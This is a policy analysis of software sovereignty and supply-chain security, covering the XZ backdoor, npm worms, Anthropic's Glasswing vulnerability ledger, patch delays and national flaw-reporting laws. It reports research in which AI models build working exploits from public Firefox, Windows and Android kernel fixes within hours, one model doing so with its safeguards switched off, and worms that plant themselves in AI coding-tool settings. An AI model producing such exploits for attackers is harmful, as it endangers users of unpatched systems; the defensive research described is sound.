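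The poisoned versions of XZ reached few Linux systems in 34 days. They were in the test versions of Debian and Fedora, in openSUSE Tumbleweed, which takes in new releases within days, and in Kali, a system for security testers. The stable versions that companies and governments normally run, including those of Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, still had an older XZ. Ubuntu delayed the beta of its next release by a week to rebuild its packages.

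National versions that update slowly would therefore have escaped. India's BOSS and Maya were safe if they used the finished releases of Debian and Ubuntu, as is usual. But Red Hat's American customers escaped for the same reason. The protection came from waiting, which any organisation can do with any supplier.

The French and Dutch desktops described earlier are built on NixOS, whose fast-moving edition included a backdoored version of XZ Utils in March 2024. The backdoor did not work there because its author had targeted the way Debian and Red Hat build their packages. A sovereign desktop based on that edition would have avoided the attack only by luck.

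Waiting to update also protects a country only if others install the new version first. Freund noticed the half-second delay because he was running Debian's test version. If every country had held back new versions of XZ for a year, nobody would have run the backdoored one and noticed the delay, and all of them might have installed it at the same time the following spring.

Building XZ at home from its public repository, where developers record changes, would have helped more directly. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged release files, so any team that built from the repository would have got a harmless copy. Supporters of national control over shared code can cite this case, since a ministry can require such builds without giving up the shared project. However, the ministry would have had to adopt that rule before anyone knew about the attack.

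### Worms in the package library

JavaScript programmers take ready-made components from npm, a public library that GitHub runs. On 14 September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, and developers and security companies raised the alarm the next day. When a programmer installed a poisoned package, the worm stole their credentials and used them to publish poisoned versions of the programmer's own packages. On 23 September CISA put the number of poisoned packages at more than 500. A second wave in November poisoned nearly 800.

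The ChainDrop worm of August 2026 shows how quickly the method reached the most popular components. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traces it to a compromised GitHub account. The Russian report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) identifies the first victim as keyv, a small storage component that 1,703 other packages use, and counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher total from the Belgian security company Aikido, perhaps because the worm was still spreading during the counts.

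*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) measures the worm's reach by normal use of the packages, so the number of people who installed a poisoned release must be far smaller. Three packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, account for almost all of the two billion, with about 450 million downloads a week together. The attackers also published through npm's system for confirming that a package comes from its real project. As with Orion's signature, users could verify where the package came from but could not tell that it was malicious.

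An office suite made in Hamburg or Chennai is exposed to such a worm if its programmers use npm, as most web programmers do. The worm also steals the programmers' credentials. An attacker could use these to put malicious code in the suite's own updates, which is how the SolarWinds attack reached its victims.

A national copy of npm that updates automatically would also copy malicious releases. npmmirror, a Chinese copy started by Alibaba's engineers, takes in new releases from npm as they appear. A national library with its own packages would also be a target. On 23 November 2026 an attacker ran commands on the servers of Hex.pm, which supplies packages for the Elixir and Erlang languages. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, reports that the Hex.pm team replaced all six servers within 13 minutes of the attack's start and confirmed that no package had changed. The attacker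 may have read email addresses and scrambled passwords. The team also advised users to fetch packages from Hex.pm itself and avoid copies until a new signing system was ready, so a government copy would have been less safe than the original for a few days.

Waiting to install new releases works better against worms. Some package tools now let users refuse any release younger than a set number of days. A one-week wait would have kept out Shai-Hulud, which people noticed within about a day, but not XZ, which went unnoticed for 34 days, or the Orion update, which went unnoticed for 262. The same wait would have done harm with Brotli, because a public exploit appeared the day after disclosure and ELLIO saw attacks by the fifth day, before the rule would have allowed the repaired version.

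Exempting security fixes from the waiting period can let attackers pass off malicious updates as fixes. Renovate, a tool that updates a project's components automatically, used to make this exemption in projects that use pnpm, a popular alternative to npm's own installer. Nesbitt reports that Renovate's developers ended it in November because someone could have attached a malicious "fix" to a published warning and had it installed at once.

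### What AI changes

The 2026 worms were fast mostly because of ordinary automation. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes a loop in which one stolen account can poison hundreds of packages within hours, without human involvement after the first break-in. AI may have helped to write the worms, though a competent programmer could have done the same work. Researchers at the American security company Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written part of Shai-Hulud, partly because of the comments and emojis in its code.

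Worms now target AI coding tools. ChainDrop also hid in the settings of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which can run commands on a programmer's machine. A national software maker that lets such tools choose and install components gives attackers a new way in, wherever its staff and servers are. State-backed attackers are also working at a larger scale. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) described a single campaign against thousands of projects. Most of them must have been small, so being small did not protect them.

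AI's clearest success in package screening is finding accidental flaws. OpenAI's tool caught the Brotli flaw, which human reviewers had missed since 2018, and a similar search might well have caught Log4Shell. The record on deliberate sabotage is poorer. Just Security notes that automated tools missed the XZ backdoor. Testing today's models on XZ would prove little, because their training data contains detailed accounts of it.

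A package registry's scanning can miss even known malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Aikido found four new npm releases containing a copy of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented, and that npm's own scanning had missed it. This is a good reason for whoever imports the code to check it again. A national team could have a model read each new release of the components it depends on and compare the packaged files with the public repository, for a small fraction of what it would cost to write replacements.

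Data localisation and local operation of foreign products would not have changed how any of these incidents began. For example, Orion's customers already ran it on their own servers. The other kinds of sovereignty would have helped in some cases, but only under conditions that a government could seldom have known in advance.

| Incident | Product written at home | Separate, slow-moving version of shared code | Shared code, built and checked at home |
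|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (2020) | Yes, against this operation; attackers can poison a national vendor too, as in Ukraine in 2017 | Impossible, since Orion was closed | Yes, with an open-source alternative and a secure build system |
| Log4Shell (2021) | Only if it contained no recent Log4j | Only if it predated the 2013 feature | Not unless a reviewer had spotted the mistake |
| XZ Utils (2024) | Only if it did without XZ | Yes, as long as others tried new versions first | Yes, if the team built from the public repository |
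| npm worms (2025–26) | Only if its programmers used no npm packages | Yes, if it held back new releases for a few days | Yes, if the team screened or delayed releases |
| Brotli (2026) | Only if it avoided Google's decoder | Not unless it predated 2018 | Yes, if the team had rebuilt from Google's latest code since February |

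## Do fixes reach users before AI-built exploits do?

Google's developers fixed the Brotli decoder in February 2026, but most of its users had no fixed version until October. Attackers can exploit a flaw while its maintainers write a fix and during the patch gap, before the fix reaches users. With AI, attackers may need only hours to build an exploit, so a country's safety depends heavily on how quickly fixes for its chosen software are written and delivered.

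### Thousands of reports, hundreds of repairs

Anthropic's public ledger gives the most detailed view of what happens after an AI model finds a flaw in open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the stages. These were the counts on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the models produced, before anyone checked it |
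| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that one of six outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that the firm judged real, including those already reported by others and those the maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to the maintainers of 680 projects: 1,862 after review and 3,225 directly, some of which may be false |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
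| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws that maintainers have since fixed |

By November the outside firms had reviewed only one in six candidates. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In the model of ten countries, that repair rate removes most of the advantage of sharing code. The share was no better than in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws (14%), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The May figure excludes less severe flaws, so the two are not strictly comparable. At the time, such flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

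The final repair rate will be higher than 12%, because many of the reports are recent and maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder publishes the flaw. Anthropic may also miss fixes that a project releases without an advisory.

Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference is largely because volunteers do most open-source repairs and have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. This helps the case for national software, since a supplier like Zoho has paid engineers who can work on a report the day it arrives. But so do Microsoft and some open-source projects. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while it was testing Mythos Preview.

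### The dispute over Glasswing's results

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, thinks Anthropic's programme has achieved little. Patrick Garrity's report for the company, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. It also counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Garrity traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used two of those flaws.

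KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, checked these numbers against Anthropic's own and found them accurate, but disagreed with how VulnCheck read them. The figure of 217 counts ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw that maintainers have patched. VulnCheck also questions how 94.2% of findings can be valid when so many are duplicates. KIberblick points out that this rate applies only to the 17% or so of findings that outside firms have reviewed, and that Anthropic openly counts duplicates as valid.

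Garrity also reads the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but Anthropic's definitions don't support this. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it describes the same flaw as another of its own findings, so the rise doesn't show what outsiders have found. Duplicates are evidence of extra work for maintainers, who had already received many of them from Anthropic. After Anthropic stopped counting duplicates, its total for reported flaws was lower in November than in October.

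The strongest criticism concerns the burden on maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked findings to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were awaiting assessment, according to VulnCheck. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings are therefore a poor guide to which reports maintainers should read first.

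KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller AI search of its own and has an interest in showing that careful checking is worthwhile. It verified each of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Checking more before reporting would save maintainers work, but it would also leave more real flaws in Anthropic's queue, where nobody can repair them.

### When maintainers take a holiday

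From 1 July to 3 August 2026, curl, whose code is in phones, cars and most Linux systems, accepted no vulnerability reports. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), Stenberg called the break the "summer of bliss" and explained that the maintainers needed rest after four months of heavy pressure. They also postponed the next release by two weeks. Customers with paid support contracts kept full service, but he wrote that anyone else's reports would wait until August, even in an emergency.

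A ministry that depends on curl could therefore have bought a contract for priority treatment without writing any software. The contract would probably cost far less than a national replacement, but it would help only as long as curl had enough people to honour it.

No known disaster occurred during the holiday. Six weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new open-source scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for years. It could have let a malicious server take over a program uploading data, though Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. If Tong had found it on 2 July, the team would not have read her report for a month.

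The OpenJS Foundation's team that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in JavaScript projects followed curl's example. OpenJS Foundation (2026) announced that it would stop all security operations from 17 September to 6 October because a surge of AI-generated reports was burning out its volunteers. Gascón, who took part in the break, writes that the team kept watch for emergencies and none came. The team issued no CVE numbers for three weeks, yet September was still its busiest month so far, with 34. Two weeks after the break ended, the Brotli flaw, eMudhra's weak keys and two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, all became public in the same week. OpenJS Foundation has scheduled another break from 18 December to 4 January, and attackers can also see these dates.

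Some projects have also made it harder for strangers to report flaws. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), people without a record of good reports can no longer use the normal reporting system and must first contact the project's security staff through a chat service. Supporters of shared software argue that the next useful report could come from anyone, but this rule will discourage some potential reporters.

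Others have given up some secrecy to save time. Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, according to *Scrutinize our assessments* on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. He expects more people to help with checking and repair, and distributors to pick up fixes sooner. But he admits attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws against curl's users. The CVE database may not receive the details until curl's next release, several weeks after they appear in its public files.

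The argument for keeping reports secret has weakened. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Jacob, 2026) quotes another mailing-list contributor, Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find a flaw that an AI model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in confidence. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a related argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that projects must release fixes faster because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit.

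Projects can speed up security releases without more staff, at least to a degree. Node.js cut its procedure for a security release from 36 steps to seven, according to the OpenJS Foundation (2026), and stopped requiring secrecy before such releases. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is paying for research on which Node.js flaws developers can safely fix publicly.

### Firefox: an exploit in an hour, a release in 19 days

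Attackers can read the changes of any project that fixes its flaws in public. Xiao and colleagues, who also tested AI on Windows fixes without the source code, measured how quickly a model could use Firefox fixes to build exploits. They chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It updates itself, and Mozilla now issues small updates roughly every week instead of every month.

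Researchers tested AI models on 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. Each model saw the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the original bug report. To pass the first stage, the model had to crash the old engine without crashing the repaired one. It then had to write an exploit that read a secret file the engine should not have been able to access.

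Claude Mythos Preview crashed the engine using 14 of the 18 fixes, the first after about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. It wrote eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, wrote two exploits with its safeguards switched off.

The fixes appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. An attacker who started work as soon as the first exploited fix appeared would have had an exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired browser. Until that release, even users who installed updates promptly could not have protected themselves.

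The test ran the engine outside the full browser, which has further defences. An attacker also has to find victims and get the exploit to them. Even so, developing an exploit used to be the slowest part of an attack. The researchers cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws each took attackers a month or more to exploit.

Closed software has an advantage at this stage. Outsiders normally see Microsoft's fix only when customers can install it, whereas open-source developers often publish a fix in their public code days or weeks before they release an update containing it. A national team that builds open-source software from the public code could close this gap by shipping each fix as soon as it appears. But it would have to recognise which changes are security fixes, and would sometimes ship code that the original project had not finished testing.

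### How much delay a fork adds

Android is the best-measured large fork. Google adapts the Linux kernel for phones, so a fix passes from the main Linux project through Google's own versions before it reaches a phone. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) compared this delay with the time an AI agent needs to attack an Android system. The study narrowed 10,301 numbered kernel flaws from 33 months to 152 that seemed to affect Android. An agent running a publicly available OpenAI model reproduced 38 of these from an ordinary app and turned 17 into exploits that gave the app full control of the device. Successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of the agent's time and cost a median of $321. Including failed attempts and screening, each exploit cost about $1,700.

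For these 17 flaws, the fixes that reached Google's monthly kernel versions took a median of 21.5 days. Including versions that had not received them, the median was at least 71 days. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, based on only eight cases in which they arrived. In nine other cases, the fix had still not arrived when the study ended.

Google controls Android and makes the Pixel, so the delay did not come from a dispute between two companies. Shehada and Qian found that a phone can receive regular kernel updates and still miss a particular fix, because each phone follows a dated version of the kernel to which Google copies only selected fixes. In four of the eight cases, the fix arrived only because Google moved the phone to a different version. Google had mentioned only three of the 17 flaws in its monthly security bulletins, so a manufacturer relying on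 them would have missed the other 14.

Small differences between kernel versions gave little protection. The agent adapted each of its 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel for a median of about $12, and to a neighbouring version for about $33. All 34 attempts succeeded. Modest kernel changes in a national Linux system would therefore probably not stop an attacker who already has an exploit for the original. Many Linux kernel exploits would probably not work on HarmonyOS, which uses Huawei's own kernel.

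Linux distributions for ordinary computers are also slow to deliver kernel fixes. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) puts the usual delay at dozens of days, and some fixes were missing for more than half a year. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (2024) found that Ubuntu copied fixes in batches, and 20% of those in Ubuntu 18.04 arrived more than 150 days late. India's Maya is built from Ubuntu, so its users have to wait for Ubuntu to release a fix and then for the Indian engineers to pass it on.

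India's other system, BOSS, is based on Debian. According to *Uncovering and Mitigating the Impact of Frozen Package Versions for Fixed-Release Linux* (2024), Debian fixed 27.3% of the cases studied before the CVE record appeared. The rest took 147 days on average. The average ranged from 65 days in one Debian release to 213 in another, and fixes came more slowly once volunteers had taken over an old release. More recently, the entry for a curl flaw in Debian's public security tracker, *CVE-2026-18924*, showed that Debian's testing version had the fix while the stable release that most users run, and the one before it, were still vulnerable.

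Averages like these probably exaggerate the danger, because maintainers put off minor flaws and fix serious ones quickly. The large distributions repaired Heartbleed within a day or so. But developers can misjudge which flaws are serious, as Microsoft did with some of the Windows flaws that Mythos Preview exploited. Nobody warned Android manufacturers about most of the 17 flaws in Shehada and Qian's study.

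Evidence on national systems is thin. *Patch2QL* (2024) compared three Linux distributions and found that openEuler, Huawei's server system, consistently took in fixes from the Linux version it was based on. However, its maintainers missed the fix for CVE-2022-1015, believing their kernel was too old to contain the flaw. The researchers found the same faulty code in it, probably because someone had copied a newer feature into the older kernel, a practice that often made maintainers lose track of later fixes. openEuler merged the repair on 18 April 2023, about a year after the flaw became public. No comparable measurements seem to exist for Kylin, BOSS or Maya.

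Forks that wait for official alerts start patching late. GitHub reviews the warnings that prompt developers to install fixes. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) found that the median review came two days after the fix for warnings that began on GitHub and 28 days after the fix for those from the US government's vulnerability database.

A fork can avoid nearly all of this delay if it follows the original closely. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) studied products that each use an open-source engine to run AI-written code in isolation from the rest of a computer. The engines' developers took at most about 26 days to release a fix. One product that always used the latest engine added almost no further delay. Another kept the same engine version for at least 471 days, although the engine's developers issued 12 releases in about the same period. Its users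 were more exposed because nobody had a duty to update the engine, and a government can give someone that duty.

### One fix on a timeline

CVE-2026-31648, a Linux kernel flaw, shows how the delays add up. Shehada and Qian's agent exploited it on a virtual Android device, but they did not test the exploit on a Pixel 10, which also had the flaw.

| Time | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Linux developers publish the fix | Can compare the old and new code | Google has to adapt the fix for Android |
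| About 14 hours of an agent's work later | Could have an exploit, at the study's median speed | Phones are still vulnerable |
| 1 July 2026 | Can use the exploit on unpatched phones | A repaired Android kernel exists for phones like the Pixel 10 |
| July to September | The same exploit may need only small changes | Google issues three Pixel 10 updates, two with a newer kernel, none with this fix |
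| 15 September | Can still use the flaw | The Pixel 10 is still vulnerable, 76 days after the repaired kernel became available |

A national desktop often has a similar chain. Suppose a distribution, a national team and a ministry each pass on the original project's fixes once a month, on unrelated dates. A fix then waits half a month on average at each step, or about 45 days in total. If all three pass on fixes every day, the average wait drops to a day and a half. That is still longer than the 14 hours the agent needed, but it leaves an attacker little time to find victims. How often each party updates therefore affects safety more than the number of parties.

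### What a state can order

Supporters of national software can reasonably reply to these figures that Google can't make phone owners install an update, but a government can order its own offices to install one and disconnect any machine without it. It can also require a domestic supplier to release repairs within a fixed number of days. A ministry with one standard desktop, like the one DAWO is building, would carry out such an order more easily than an office running fifty combinations of old software.

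A government does not need national software to order that fixes be installed, however. Since 2021, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has set deadlines for federal offices to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using, whoever wrote the program. Organisations can also buy fast updates. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service typically offers a fix to 90% of a customer's machines within seven days and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. They calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those machines had received the fix. A government could demand a quicker schedule from its own IT department without changing supplier.

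Control over the code helps when the supplier causes the delay, because a ministry can build a repaired LibreOffice itself but has to wait for Microsoft to repair Word. AI makes it cheaper to find the fixes worth adopting. Shehada and Qian spent less than $1,200 screening 33 months of Linux kernel flaws for those likely to endanger Android, and a national team could run a similar search on its own system every day.

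Fast updating is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and grounded flights around the world. A state that pushed every fix to every office within hours would risk a similar failure. It would also have to break the specialised programs that some offices rely on or leave those offices without the fix. Hospitals and power stations often can't restart their equipment whenever a fix arrives. It would be sensible to try each update on a small share of machines for a few hours first. This would take longer than an attacker needs, but far less time than the delays in the Android and Debian figures.

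Ordering users to install fixes does not help when no fix has been written. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, 88% had no known fix, so a ministry using the affected projects would have had to write its own. Its engineers could do that only if they knew about the flaw, and under coordinated disclosure Anthropic normally tells only the project's maintainers.

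## Do national reporting rules and data localisation weaken shared discovery?

Governments increasingly require companies to report flaws and attacks to the authorities as well as to the people who can fix them. China requires software makers to report flaws within two days, the EU requires a report within 24 hours once attackers are using a flaw, and India requires organisations to report attacks within six hours. Despite their similarly short deadlines, the three rules give governments very different information.

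### Who must tell whom

China's rules, issued by the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, took effect on 1 September 2021. According to Duan and Xie (2021), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, the Cyberspace Administration coordinates supervision and MIIT has general charge. Under Article 7, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must send the details to MIIT within two days. The ministry's platform immediately passes them to a police information centre and to CNCERT, the national response team.

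The rules also normally bar people who find a flaw from publishing it before the maker has a fix, or from publishing tools designed to exploit it. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, they also may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone overseas except the product's own provider. A Chinese engineer can therefore report an unpublished Linux flaw to the Linux kernel's developers, but not to a foreign bank that runs Linux. A coalition such as Akrites, which collects reports on other people's software, would probably be a forbidden recipient unless it maintained the package itself.

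Lawyers differ on who must meet the two-day deadline. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies it to network operators too, which would cover almost any organisation with a computer network. Article 7 applies it to product providers, and a separate article tells operators to check and repair flaws in their networks. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company may report flaws even if Article 7 does not require it to.

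The EU's duty begins much later in the life of a flaw. Under the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within two weeks of a fix becoming available. The report goes to the response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main European base and, normally at the same time, to ENISA. The national team then forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

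These duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, open-source foundations and similar bodies will not have to report until December 2027, and voluntary reports of other flaws will come in a later phase. Manufacturers fill in the forms by hand because the platform has no automated interface yet.

The *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B* (2022), issued by India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, require companies, data centres and government bodies to report 20 types of incident within six hours of noticing them, from data breaches to "targeted scanning" of critical networks. The directions do not require someone who finds a flaw that nobody has used in an attack to tell the government, and the finder may tell whoever can fix it.

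| | China (2021) | EU (from September 2026) | India (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers of network products | Manufacturers; open-source foundations from December 2027 | Companies, service providers, data centres, government bodies |
| What triggers a report | Learning of any flaw in the product | Reliable evidence that attackers have exploited the flaw; severe incidents | An attack or breach on a list of 20 types |
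| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Six hours |
| First recipient | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA | CERT-In |
| Limit on telling foreigners | Only the product's provider, until publication | None | None in the directions |

AI widens the gap between the Chinese and European reporting duties. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of those flaws. If European manufacturers had owned all the affected products, the EU rule would have required two reports, while the Chinese rule would have required 442. As AI gets better at finding flaws, the Chinese ministry's list of unfixed ones grows, because makers take weeks to fix flaws that a model can find in an afternoon.

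India's six-hour reporting duty could also flood CERT-In with reports that need no action if operators report every probe of a critical network. Automated scanning of the internet is constant, and AI agents make it easier.

### Where Chinese reports go

Beijing's stated purpose is fairly ordinary. The industry ministry published a draft in 2019 "to implement the Cybersecurity Law" and strengthen vulnerability management, according to *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. The law aims to protect cyberspace sovereignty, national security and the rights of citizens, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown centre. A state that knows of a flaw early can warn its power companies and press a slow vendor to fix it. The ban on early publication protects users of unrepaired products, which is also the aim of coordinated disclosure. Chinese officials can point out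 that the American government has kept flaws secret for its own spies.

Critics worry about who reads the reports. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, uses public Chinese documents to trace where reports go after they reach the ministry. CNCERT shares flaws with technical partners through its own database. The partners included the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, as well as a university and a security company with past links to military hacking. Cary told The World (2024) that an American equivalent would be to make companies report flaws to CISA, which would then work on the database with the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

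The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* treats the study as showing that state hackers receive the flaws. The documents show that organisations involved in hacking have access to them, but don't trace any flaw from a company's report to an attack. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, says more directly that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft said in November 2022 that a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups probably reflected the law's first full year. The link is a correlation, and many other things changed that year.

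Leaked messages from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for government clients, come closest to showing a flaw passing from its finder to hackers working for the state. According to Insurance Journal (2025), employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs for the Atlantic Council, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The messages concern a contest, not the compulsory reports, but they suggest that the police regard other people's discoveries as a resource for hackers.

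Alibaba's case shows how Beijing enforces the duty. The industry ministry learned of Log4Shell from a source other than Alibaba on 9 December 2021, 15 days after the Alibaba engineer had reported it to Apache. The ministry suspended the company's partnership in its information-sharing platform for six months. Alibaba Cloud replied that the engineer had followed normal industry practice and that the company had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

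The rules did not forbid him to tell Apache, the software's provider, and the offence was failing to tell the ministry as well. Had Alibaba met the two-day deadline, Chinese officials would have known of the flaw about two weeks before Apache released its fix, long enough to protect Chinese networks or to attack foreign ones. A suspension from a partnership is a mild penalty, but it showed Chinese security teams that they could be punished for reporting a flaw abroad without also reporting it at home. Some may now report to both. Others may decide that reporting a flaw in a foreign project isn't worth the trouble, and the project would not know that a report had been withheld.

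### Microsoft stops sharing early

Foreign companies have also responded to the law. Since 2008 Microsoft has given selected security firms details of flaws shortly before it publishes the fixes, so that their products can detect attacks from the first day. At least a dozen Chinese firms belonged to this programme.

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a contest in Berlin. Microsoft prepared a fix for 8 July. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said members of the programme received notices about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, a day before the fix. The fix was incomplete, and by late July attackers had broken into more than 400 organisations. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

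In August Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had restricted the programme. Firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive sample code demonstrating a flaw. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fix.

Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation, and the dates fit. But Microsoft has not published the result of any inquiry, and the attackers could have learned of the flaw in other ways. The contest in May had made it public that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had been maintaining the product. No evidence ties those engineers to the attack either.

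Chinese users of Microsoft products are less well protected since the change, whether or not anyone leaked, because their security suppliers now start work on the day the fix appears, when attackers do. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview needed 31 minutes after a Windows fix to cause its first crash, so a few days of warning matter more than they did when attackers took weeks. China's ban on telling foreigners about flaws before publication may harm China less than the foreign response, which has been to share less with China.

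### Europe's collection of unfixed flaws

The original EU proposal would have required manufacturers to report exploited flaws to ENISA within 24 hours. In October 2023 about fifty security specialists, including people from ESET, Rapid7 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed an open letter opposing it. They argued that because a fix often takes longer than a day, dozens of agencies would see a running list of unfixed flaws. Governments could use the list for spying, thieves could steal it, and manufacturers might become less willing to work with researchers. The signatories wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack, and they wanted reporting to be required only after a fix existed.

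Their fear of theft had a precedent. The NSA kept a Windows flaw for its own use for more than five years, until someone stole the tool that exploited it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, criminals or state hackers still used the tool to spread WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya used it in June.

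Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline and added safeguards. Reports go first to one national team, and information about a flaw without a remedy must move "on a need-to-know basis". In exceptional circumstances the team may hold a report back from the other countries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lists the grounds:

- The manufacturer expects to have a remedy within 72 hours.
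- The report itself would be enough for someone to build an exploit.
- A partial report gives the other teams all they need to protect users.
- The finder and the maker are still working through coordinated disclosure.
- The receiving team, or ENISA's platform, has had a security breach, or the team can't keep the information confidential.

The last ground lets one government judge another's competence. The regulation lists outdated software and a severe lack of resources as reasons to doubt a national team, and the team must then provide evidence that it has dealt with the problem.

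A manufacturer can separately ask that ENISA see only an outline. According to *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, the manufacturer ticks a box on the 72-hour form, chooses one of three reasons and may add an explanation. The national team decides whether to accept the request.

The safeguards protect better against theft than against spying. Articles 14 to 17, which govern reporting, do not ban passing a report to an intelligence service. Still, the list is much shorter than China's and contains only flaws that some attacker already knows about. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls a list of unfixed flaws a potential "shopping list for attackers". That is fair if the list leaks, because a flaw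 that one gang was quietly using would become available to all of them.

AI may lead national teams to delay sharing reports more often. When the Commission adopted the rule on delay in December 2025, it expected a report to be enough to build an exploit only "in rare cases", such as when the flawed version differs slightly from a safe one. Models can now build exploits for Windows from the old and new files and a short notice, so a cautious national team could justify delaying a large share of its reports. Other countries would then hear of those flaws only when the fixes came out, and the warning system would protect few people beyond the first country. The platform has been open for less than three months, so it is too early to tell how often teams use the exception.

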